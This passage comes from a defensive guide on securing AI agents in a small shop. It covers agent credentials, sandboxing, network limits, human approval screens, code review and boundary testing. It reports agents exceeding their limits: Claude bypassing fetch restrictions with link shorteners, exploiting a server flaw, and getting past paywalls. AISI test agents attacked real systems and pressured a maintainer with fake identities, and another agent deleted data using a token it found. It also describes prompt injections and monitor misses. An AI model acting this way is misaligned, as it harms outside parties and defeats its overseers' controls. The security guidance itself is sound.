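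According to NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the centre has released a summary of the comments and is taking further feedback as it publishes new material. A draft project description is still to come. NIST has also begun a series of posts. The August post covered bad habits such as shared passwords and permanent keys, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October.

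In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. They cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, as Jadhav (2026) explains in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. The guidelines are for US government agencies and their cloud providers, so a small firm is more likely to benefit through its suppliers than by applying them itself.

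Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found broad industry support for giving each agent unique credentials and limited permissions, and for revoking them fast enough to keep up with software. Respondents also agreed that NIST's current digital identity guidelines are a foundation but are incomplete for agents.

The technical details are less settled. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals for authorising agents, both called AAuth. One, by Dick Hardt, has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. A supplier that advertises "AAuth support" could therefore mean either one. A third effort, at the Internet Engineering Task Force, is developing an identity system for agents called AIMS.

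A small organisation has little reason to wait for these proposals, because many business services already support separate accounts, limited keys and OAuth logins. When choosing a new service for an agent, the shop can check whether its keys can be limited to one action, set to expire and cancelled individually.

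## Sandboxing: limits on files, processes and network

A narrow key limits what an agent can do at one service, but not what it can do on the computer where it runs. A sandbox is an execution environment that limits the files, processes and network an agent can reach. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data found its token in a file unrelated to its task. In a sandbox with only the files for that task, it would probably never have seen the token.

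Sandboxes matter most for agents that run code, because a program the agent writes can do anything its user account permits. The kitchenware shop's support agent has four narrow tools and no shell, so the shop needs a sandbox only for the program that opens attachments. But suppose the shop also wants a coding agent to fix faults in its website. That agent would have to install packages, run a copy of the site and look at the pages it has changed.

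### Why a harness is not a sandbox

Many harnesses let the agent open only the files in one project folder. The harness can enforce this rule when the model requests a file by name. If the model requests to run a test program instead, the harness can check the command that starts the program, but not which files the program then opens. Like an MCP server on a laptop, the program can normally open any file that the logged-in user can.

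Network access leaves the same gap. The shop's reply tool can write only to the customer who sent the ticket, but a script could contact any mail server directly. OpenAI warns that a shell with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls.

A sandbox enforces its limits beneath the agent's programs, usually in the operating system, so they also apply to anything those programs start. File limits determine which files the agent can read and change. Process limits determine which other programs it can see, start or stop, and how much memory and processor time it can use. Without process limits, the agent might take over a browser that is logged in to the organisation's bank account. Egress control determines where the agent's environment can send data.

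The shop also has to decide whether to run the harness inside the sandbox too. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes running the model's tool actions in a sandbox. If the harness stays outside, the agent's code can't reach its logs, settings or keys. Putting everything inside is simpler, but the agent's code may then be able to change the harness's settings. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC's August advice is to separate the agent's execution from the supporting infrastructure and the model service where possible.

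### Four kinds of sandbox

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the machine they run on. The most important shared part is often the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open files, start other programs or use the network. A flaw in a shared part can let the agent escape the sandbox.

| Kind | What it isolates | What it still shares | What it costs a small team |
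|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | One program and whatever it starts; the kernel refuses forbidden requests | The kernel, and every file or connection the rules don't cover | Little, since some coding agents offer it as a setting, but someone must check the rules |
| Container | A program with its own view of files, processes and network | The host's kernel, and any folders the user connects | Free software, but someone must write the configuration and keep it updated |
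| Virtual machine | A whole simulated computer with its own kernel | The software that simulates the hardware, and any shared folders or clipboard | Several gigabytes of memory and disk, and a second operating system to update |
| Hosted environment | The agent's code, on a supplier's machines instead of the shop's | The supplier's infrastructure, and whatever files and keys the shop sends there | Usage fees, and trust in the supplier; little upkeep |

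A user can accidentally undo a container's isolation. If a developer mounts their whole home folder in a container, the container protects nothing in that folder. A container that can control the container engine can usually take over the host. On Macs and Windows machines, containers normally run inside a Linux virtual machine, which adds some protection, but the agent can still reach any mounted folder.

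A virtual machine is usually the strongest option a small team can run itself, although a skilled enough agent can break out of one. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who found that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model with strong hacking skills, succeeded often enough to remove "all doubt". The tester explains that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many features that might contain a flaw, and that even running it with a display adds more. An agent that fixes a shop's website has no instructions to break out, so this result is weak evidence of how likely it is to escape. It is still a good reason to turn off shared clipboards and other unused features, install updates promptly, and keep the customer database off the same machine.

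The security engineer akingscote (2026) calls the range of sandboxing products "exhaustive and exhausting" in *Sandboxing and AI*. A small team will probably do better with a sandbox that someone there can configure correctly than with the strongest one on the market. A container with no network access is enough for the shop's attachment reader. One file goes in, plain text comes out, and the shop deletes the container. If nobody at the shop can look after a virtual machine, a hosted environment is probably easiest for the coding agent, provided the shop can block that environment's network access. Operating-system restrictions are a reasonable minimum for an agent on a laptop.

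### Setting up the sandbox

The order of these steps matters, because each one reduces what the later ones have to protect.

1. **Start with a disposable workspace.** The shop creates a fresh environment for each task and deletes it afterwards, so a bad package or an altered setting doesn't carry over into the next task. Anything worth keeping, such as the corrected code, comes out as files that a person can inspect.
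2. **Copy in only the files the task needs.** For a fault on the checkout page, these are the website's code and a small database of made-up customers. Copying is safer than connecting a folder, because the agent can't damage the original. The copy should leave out the project's history, which may contain old keys.
3. **Keep standing keys outside.** A broker can add them to approved requests. If the sandbox is on a rented cloud server, the shop should also block the internal address from which programs can request the server's own credentials.
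4. **Close the network.** This includes the office network as well as the internet, since a file server or printer may trust any machine in the building. If the task needs packages, the shop can install them in an empty environment first, close the network, and only then copy in its own files.
5. **Open only the destinations the task needs.** The shop can use an allowlist of destinations or a proxy, which is a program that passes on requests to the outside.

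The NCSC recommends allowlists or "service-aware" proxies for whatever connections remain. A service-aware proxy can distinguish between requests to the same service. For example, it could let the agent download packages from a registry but not upload any, and limit downloads to packages the shop has approved. OpenAI describes a coding agent that reads planted instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. A proxy with an approved list would stop the installation even if the agent followed the instructions, but the test would need separate protection.

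A proxy can control an agent's network traffic only if the sandbox blocks direct connections. Setting the agent's software to use the proxy isn't enough, because another program can ignore that setting. Because most web traffic is encrypted, an ordinary proxy can identify which site the agent is contacting, but not which page or account, unless it decrypts the traffic or makes the request itself.

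A link can also redirect the agent from one address to another. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. A proxy that checks every address in the redirect chain, not just the first, would block a redirect to a site that isn't on the allowlist.

Someone should then test the limits from inside the sandbox. At the shop, the developer could run a short script that tries to reach an unlisted website, the office file server and a document in their own home folder. All three attempts should fail.

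Three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 show the danger of skipping this check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that another organisation's test environment had internet access by mistake, and that Claude models in it gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation of this kind.

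The testers had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. Anthropic thinks this may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real. It therefore advises stating a limit as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as a claim about the environment. The shop can add this sentence to its agent's instructions. It doesn't replace closing the network, but if someone leaves the network open by mistake, the agent will still have correct instructions.

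### How data leaves through a permitted destination

An allowlist controls which services can receive data, but not what the data contains or who can see it once it arrives. Coding agents often need access to a repository, which stores a project's code, and the same hosting service may hold both private and public repositories.

Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, reports a finding by Glow, published in September, of more than 13,000 screenshots that AI agents had leaked into public repositories. The images exposed customer records and unreleased features. That is an average of about 38 images per firm:

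`13,000 ÷ 343 ≈ 38`

As with the keys that Claude Code saved in public projects, the total doesn't show how often the problem occurs. But the firms included some of the largest US companies, so having a security team doesn't rule it out.

A coding agent may take screenshots to check whether a page looks right after a change. If the shop's agent tested the order page with real data, a screenshot might show a customer's name and address. The agent could upload that image to the code-hosting service if the allowlist permitted it, and a filter that searched outgoing text for customer names might miss names in a picture. If the workspace contained only made-up customers, the screenshot would not expose any real customer's details.

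The shop can examine each permitted destination in the same way.

| Destination | Why the agent needs it | How data could leave | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | To run the model | The harness sends the whole context there | Keep unneeded files out of the workspace |
| Package registry | To download packages | An upload to a stranger's account | Downloads of approved packages only |
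| Code-hosting service | To fetch code and propose changes | An upload to a public repository | A program outside the sandbox that sends code only to the shop's private repository |
| Documentation site | To look up instructions | Text inside a requested web address | A saved copy |

The last row is easy to overlook because reading a web page seems only to bring data in. When Anthropic released a web-fetching tool in September 2025, it recommended using the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive (Willison, 2025, *Claude API*).

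### How agents behaved in tests

In July 2026 AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, using virtual machines to isolate the agents from its other systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions in ten of the runs that went beyond the test and affected or targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

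The agents used internet access that AISI had provided so that they could download tools for the task. None of them escaped the sandbox or tried to. The virtual machines protected AISI's other systems, but they couldn't protect people on the internet from an agent that was allowed to contact them. Installing the tools beforehand might have removed the need for open access, although AISI also wanted the agents to have what a human attacker would have.

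The case also shows a limit of disposable workspaces. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. Deleting the first agent's virtual machine would not have removed them, because they were on an outside service.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (about 3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs. These rates are rough because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

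A small firm's agent works under very different conditions from those in AISI's tests. AISI had asked the models to hack a simulated network, with the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic, reporting on its own incidents in September, judged such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

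However, less serious behaviour has appeared outside formal tests. Anthropic's October report covers both evaluations and internal use of Claude. Besides using link shorteners, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

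These cases are closer to what a small firm might experience, because an agent that researches suppliers or fills in forms meets the same kinds of obstacle. Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes live monitoring of tests and new limits on internet access, which allowed AISI to resume most of its evaluations by October.

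A firm can easily leave a gap in its sandbox by mistake. Even Anthropic, reviewing its internal evaluations in August, found configuration errors that its models had used, although none led to a compromise of outside systems. Fixing such errors protects the firm whichever model it uses.

### Protection and lost usefulness

A closed network also prevents useful work. The Next Web (2026) describes a debate among cybersecurity specialists over whether test sandboxes should have controlled internet access, because a sealed sandbox may not resemble the conditions the tests are meant to measure. In the shop, a closed network stops the coding agent from downloading a missing package. The agent also can't check the payment service's current documentation, so it may write code for a version that no longer exists.

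A blocked agent may also look for a way around its limits. Anthropic notes that when agents can't complete an evaluation task, they often try other routes, which makes them more likely to act outside the intended scope. The shop should therefore tell its agent to stop when it reaches a limit and report what it needs.

OpenAI says staff should know which boundary blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. It also prefers temporary permissions to permanent ones. If the agent needs the payment service's documentation, for example, the developer could save the relevant pages in the workspace, or allow access to the site for one afternoon while the workspace contains no private data.

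A sandbox can make an agent easier to use by reducing the number of approval requests. Without one, the harness may ask for approval before every command, since any command could damage the laptop. In a disposable workspace with no network access, the agent can run tests and delete files freely, and the harness needs to ask only when the agent needs to reach a new network destination or when its work is ready to leave the workspace. The shop can measure the difference by counting approval requests for a week with the sandbox and a week without it. It should also count blocked tasks, because fewer approval requests are no improvement if the sandbox stops half the work.

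The corrected website code eventually has to run outside the sandbox, on the live site, with access to real orders. The sandbox limits what the agent can do while writing that code, but it can't make the code safe, so someone has to review it before it goes live.

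## Human approval and review

At the kitchenware shop, a person must approve refunds above £40 and any website code before it leaves the sandbox. People can notice things that a fixed rule misses, such as a refund that meets every condition but makes no sense. To do so, they need enough information to judge the request and enough attention left to use it.

### Deciding which actions need a person

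The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. A ticket that tricks the agent into issuing a bad refund could also make it treat the refund as routine and skip approval.

Three questions are enough to sort most actions: how much harm could the action do, can someone undo it, and does it leave the organisation? The third question matters because nobody can take back an email or a published page once a stranger has read it. The shop might answer them as follows.

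| Action | Possible harm | Can the shop undo it? | Leaves the shop? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label a ticket | Small | Yes | No | The agent |
| Answer the ticket's sender | Small | No | Yes | The agent, with a fixed recipient |
| Refund up to £40 | Small | Rarely | Yes | A person at first, later the agent within its daily limit |
| Refund above £40 | Moderate | Rarely | Yes | The bookkeeper |
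| Change the live website | Large | Usually | Yes | A reviewer |
| Delete orders or logs | Large | Only from a backup | No | Staff; the agent has no tool for it |
| Email every customer | Large | No | Yes | Staff; the agent has no tool for it |

The powers in the last two rows need no approval step because the agent doesn't need them. If an agent can delete logs, the agencies advise holding every deletion request until a person has reviewed it, since deleting logs could hide earlier activity.

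A program outside the model has to hold each request until someone answers and treat silence as a refusal. The agent must also not be able to approve its own requests. If the bookkeeper approves refunds by replying to an email, an agent that can send mail from the bookkeeper's account could approve them itself.

### What an approval request must contain

OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because the name of a familiar service tells them little. For a refund, the request might read:

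```
Effect:       refund £85.00
Record:       order 4502, one casserole dish, delivered 28 November
Destination:  the card that paid for the order
Can we undo it?  No
Expires:      5 pm today
```

The line about undoing follows a recommendation in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 about agents' permission requests. The refund program should fill in every line from the shop's records, not from the agent's summary.

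Some harmful requests look normal even with these details. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the approver can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

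They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
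| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Rearranging the facts has a less certain benefit, because the adjusted estimate ranges from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although unsafe requests were far more common than they would be in an office.

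The fourth screen relies on software that tracks where each file's contents came from, and a small firm is unlikely to build such software. For a single task, the firm can get a similar result by having a script produce the totals file and letting the email tool attach only that script's output.

### Approving one exact action

An approval should cover only the action that the person saw. Otherwise the agent could get approval for an £85 refund and then request £850, or replace a file's contents after someone has approved sending it.

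Payment law already deals with this problem. *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, a chapter of an EU payments regulation, requires payment companies to show the payer the amount and the payee, and to create an authentication code specific to both. Any change to either makes the code invalid. The shop's refund program can work in the same way:

1. The agent proposes a refund, and the program saves the order, item and amount under a new number. The agent can't edit the saved request.
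2. The bookkeeper reads the saved request and approves that number.
3. The program checks that the order still qualifies, in case someone has refunded it by phone in the meantime, and then carries out the saved request once.
4. If the agent wants to change anything, the program creates a new request, which needs its own approval.

The program can save a file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents do, and check the file against it just before sending.

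An "always allow" button removes this protection. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a tool shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. They also want tools to distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. If the bookkeeper refuses an £85 refund, the agent might propose £39 on the same order, so the program should let the bookkeeper block all further refunds on that order.

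### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

For a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and told them only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

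The testers were working on someone else's project in an artificial environment, so they had less reason to be careful than a business owner would. But two independent studies also found weak scrutiny. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to report this (70%) than those who didn't (43%), so warning staff about the risks may do little by itself.

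In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant. It attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked about 60% of those seven, while people who first wrote standing rules blocked about 40%. The rule-writers had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far.

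Poor prompts also weaken human review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 cases, the user had approved actions automatically, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

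### What happened when automatic checks replaced some prompts

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to approve or block actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. The agent can read files and edit project files without a check, but the second model checks shell commands and web requests. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, because the agent's explanations might persuade it and the tool results might contain planted instructions.

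In a test with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands. Testers had approved 800 of those, and they caught only six that auto mode missed. Adding tired reviewers to auto mode would therefore have raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic's earlier test used 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The check missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's permission. Some of the 52 cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so attentive people do catch such things. The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

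Results from real use also favour the automatic check. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the product. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

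In Yan's study, however, asking people fewer questions saved effort but didn't make them more careful. In one group, a model handled eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Users in this group blocked about 54% of the actions that went too far, slightly less than users who decided on every action. But the study took only about 11 minutes, so it couldn't show the decline that Anthropic measured after 50 requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) calculates that referring every action to a reviewer who is getting tired can be less safe than referring fewer, but this result comes from a model of fatigue, not from observing people.

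For a small firm that uses a coding agent, an automatic check is probably safer than having a person answer hundreds of approval prompts a week. The firm should find out which mode it already uses, because Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August.

### Reviewing code that an agent wrote

Unlike a dangerous command, which does damage when it runs, harmful code does nothing until someone puts it on the live site. The shop therefore has time to review code properly and can make the review compulsory.

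A coding agent normally submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that people can inspect before merging it into the main code. The main code should be on a protected branch, which means that the code-hosting service refuses any change that doesn't meet the owner's conditions. OpenAI's example agent may open a draft pull request but not merge it. The shop could use these settings, where its hosting plan offers them:

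- Nobody can change the main branch directly, including administrators.
- Every change needs an approval, which lapses if anyone adds more code afterwards.
- The tests must pass, and changes to the tests or publishing settings need separate approval.
- The agent's account can't merge changes or alter these settings.

The reviewer should be someone other than the person who gave the agent the task. The requester knows what the code is supposed to do and may assume it does. Hosting services can usually stop authors from approving their own changes, but if the agent has its own account, the service treats the agent as the author and lets the requester approve. The organisation therefore needs its own rule that requesters can't approve changes they asked the agent to make.

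Code written by agents is hard to review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers had difficulty with large changes or changes across several files, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Only 21% had another developer review the agent's code. The shop can make review easier by giving the agent one fault to fix at a time and rejecting any change that is too long to read carefully.

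An organisation with a single developer can't have a second developer check everything, but it can share out parts of the review:

- The developer reads the change the next morning, instead of straight after working on it with the agent.
- A colleague who doesn't write code tries the change on a test copy and checks the list of altered files. A fix to the delivery page shouldn't touch the login code.
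- An outside developer reviews changes to logins, payments or customer data, even if that costs an hour's fee.
- The shop keeps the previous version ready to restore, although restoring it won't recover leaked data.

If nobody in the organisation can read code, it shouldn't publish code written by an agent that handles payments or personal details. A hosted shop service is safer because its supplier maintains the code that handles them.

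### Can another model do the review?

A firm with one developer could use a second model as the second reviewer, but agents that review each other's work may all miss a problem that none of them is responsible for. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and human approval as well for high stakes.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams made up of a project manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The test group of 100 patients included 28 with sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at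 least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if everyone else cost nothing, the average would be:

`27 × $4,000 ÷ 100 = $1,080`

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less with two other models.

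The researchers tried having coders review each other, pairing each coder with a reviewer, and having the manager review everything, each with and without instructions to look for safety problems. None of these reliably closed the gap. Naming one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and authority to change any file, worked well with three of the five models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

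Responsibility seems to explain much of this. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The same combination also worked best in a second task, recommending news articles, but the explanation fitted less well there.

The study covers only Claude models and tasks with a built-in conflict, so it doesn't show that models are poor at finding ordinary bugs. A model reviewer may well catch a mistake that a tired developer would miss. The results suggest that making one reviewer responsible for the outcome is more useful than adding reviewers. In a small organisation, that reviewer should be a named person with a page of written limits and the power to stop a release. A model reviewer can reject a change or raise a question, but its approval shouldn't be enough to publish code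 or send money.

### Keeping approval worth the time

Critics of approval steps say that people either approve everything or spend all the time the agent saved. Both can happen if the shop asks for too many approvals. At 33 seconds per decision, the median for the best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues, approving every reply would take:

`80 replies × 33 seconds = 44 minutes a day`

Once the spending caps have proved reliable, the bookkeeper has far fewer refunds to approve. With perhaps only one or two larger refunds a day, the bookkeeper would have time to open each ticket and look at the photo of the broken dish.

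Other actions can go ahead without approval if they are easy to cancel or undo. The shop could hold each reply for ten minutes so that staff can cancel it, or move deleted files to a bin for 30 days. This doesn't work for anything that takes effect at once and can't be undone.

People may also judge a plan more critically than a series of separate steps. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of its permission requests. Users probably rejected many of those plans because they disagreed with the approach, not because they saw a danger. Plan approval is still a good way to catch misunderstandings early, as long as payments and other serious actions still require their own approvals.

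The shop can also test its approvers by occasionally adding a made-up request that they should refuse, with the refund program set to discard it whatever they answer. If the bookkeeper approves it, the shop should first check how many requests the bookkeeper gets and what the screen shows. If the bookkeeper catches the made-up requests but has never refused a genuine one of the same kind, the agent could probably handle requests of that kind without approval, within a cap.

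## Testing and staged release

The kitchenware shop's bookkeeper has already confirmed in two tests that the refund program enforces its limits. The bookkeeper sent the requests directly to the program, so the results hold whichever model the agent uses. Each path in the threat model needs a test like this before the agent handles real tickets.

### Testing the boundary instead of the model

If the support manager puts a hostile ticket in a trial mailbox and the agent ignores the planted instructions, the manager has learned only that the model resisted one ticket once. No request reached the refund cap, so the manager still doesn't know whether the cap is switched on.

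A model can also look secure because it does very little. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against injection, reports trials in the AgentDojo test environment in which no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded. In the records, the model often put off payments when the request left out details, so for their experiments the researchers told it that it had enough information to act.

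To test a boundary, the shop can replace the model with a short script that makes the harmful request, and leave the harness, tools and permissions as they are. The script behaves like a model that obeys every planted instruction. For each path, the tester takes four steps:

1. Set up made-up customers and a test payment account.
2. Send a permitted request and check that it works. Otherwise an expired key could look like a successful defence.
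3. Send the harmful request, then look for its effect at the service itself, such as in the payment service's own list of refunds.
4. Switch off the boundary in the test copy and send the request again. This time the harm should happen. If it doesn't, something else blocked the request, and the boundary remains untested.

If a supplier's platform does not let the shop replace the model, the tester can openly ask the agent to make the forbidden request, or call the service directly with the agent's key. If the agent declines, the tester records the boundary as untested, not as passed.

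Published attack success rates often don't measure whether an attack caused harm. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for building injection tests, counts an attack aimed at a tool call as successful once the agent requests the call with the right arguments, even if the tool never runs. This is a fair way to compare models, but an agent could score badly even if the shop's refund program blocked every bad refund.

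The shop's scripted tests might look like this.

| Path | Scripted request | The test passes only if |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer's order | Give the lookup tool a different ticket's number | It returns only the current sender's orders |
| Email to other customers | Add a second recipient to a reply | Only the ticket's sender receives a message |
| Large refund | Refund an item priced at £40.01, then three £20 items from one order | The payment service shows no more than £40 for either order |
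| Deleted tickets | Use the agent's key to delete a test ticket | The helpdesk refuses and the ticket is still there |
| Too many refunds | Make nine refunds, then request two more at the same moment | Only one of the two goes through |
| Endless loop | Call the model repeatedly with the spending limit set to £1 | The calls stop at about £1 |

The delivery note doesn't need its own script, because the harmful request is the same whichever text prompted it. The tester should also try cases programmers tend to forget, such as an item with no price or the same item twice. Finally, the tester should shut down the refund program and confirm that refunds stop.

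### Combinations of tools

OpenAI recommends treating tests of tool combinations as seriously as tests of single tools. The shop has four tools, but only the reply and refund tools have an effect outside it. Any of the other three tools could come before each of them, which gives a short list to check:

`2 × 3 = 6 ordered pairs`

The most important pair is an order lookup followed by a reply. The tester gives each made-up customer an address containing a unique nonsense word. The script then handles two customers' tickets in turn and copies everything in its context into each reply. If the first customer's word appears in the second customer's reply, the harness isn't giving each ticket a fresh context. A real model would rarely copy so much, but the script shows the most a model could disclose.

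Some combinations also involve people. For example, a staff member can refund a test order by hand, and then the script can request the same refund. The program should refuse the second request.

### Revoked keys and the stop control

The shop has to test both stopping the agent and cancelling its access. OpenAI warns that ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

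To test key cancellation, the tester creates a spare key with the agent's permissions, saves a copy and cancels the key at the service. A harmless request using the copy should then fail. If the service uses OAuth, the tester also times how long an access token issued before the cancellation keeps working. If it works for another 50 minutes, the shop should record that in the threat model, because a thief could use a stolen token for that long after the cancellation.

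For the stop control, the script labels one test ticket every two seconds while a colleague presses stop. If the last label appears 30 seconds later, the agent has completed about 15 more actions:

`30 ÷ 2 = 15`

That might be acceptable for labels but not for payments. The tester should check again an hour later and after restarting the machine, in case a scheduled retry has started the agent again. Dehghantanha lists the time needed to contain an agent as a measure worth recording. The person who covers holidays should run this test from the written instructions, since they may have to follow them alone.

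### What a clean result proves

A few well-chosen tests are enough for a program that compares £40.01 with £40, because it should give the same answer every time, but tests of a model's behaviour need many more trials because its answers vary. These tests are still worth running, because a model that resists hostile tickets will send fewer of the bad replies that the boundaries do not block.

Suppose the complete agent handles 100 hostile test tickets and no attack succeeds. If the true success rate is `p`, the chance of a clean result in `n` independent trials is `(1 − p)^n`. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

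`(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n`

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen, for samples of more than 30 patients. After 100 clean trials, the agent's true failure rate may still be 3%. Over 50 hostile tickets, the chance of at least one success would then be:

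`1 − 0.97^50 ≈ 78%`

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 50 hostile tickets, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 78% |
| 300 | 1% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Few small organisations could write 3,000 different hostile tickets, and even that many would not be conclusive. The rule requires independent trials with a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook. A hundred small variations on one ticket are not independent, because whatever stops one may stop them all.

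The probability of success also may not stay constant against an adaptive attacker, who can use each failure to choose a better next attempt. The 3% figure applies to tickets like those in the test, and a real attacker will look for a different kind. The adapted attacks that CAISI developed, described earlier, show why blocking every old attack in a test is weak evidence that an agent is secure.

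### Deciding what counts as an attack

Before counting successes, the shop has to decide what a customer is allowed to influence. Wang and colleagues distinguish participants, whose information the task needs, from bystanders, whose content the agent only happens to come across. Bystanders should not direct the agent at all. Participants may supply facts, but trying to make a decision that belongs to someone else counts as an attack.

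A customer may write to the shop's agent that a plate arrived broken. If this is a lie and the agent refunds the plate, the shop has suffered ordinary fraud, which a better model might not prevent. But a customer who writes that the manager has already approved the refund is claiming an authority that customers don't have. If the agent acts on that claim, the test should count it as a successful injection.

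The hostile tickets should also include attempts to alter an action the agent would take anyway, such as by changing the amount of a refund. In one of Wang and colleagues' environments, these attacks succeeded more often than attempts to add a new action.

### Public test suites

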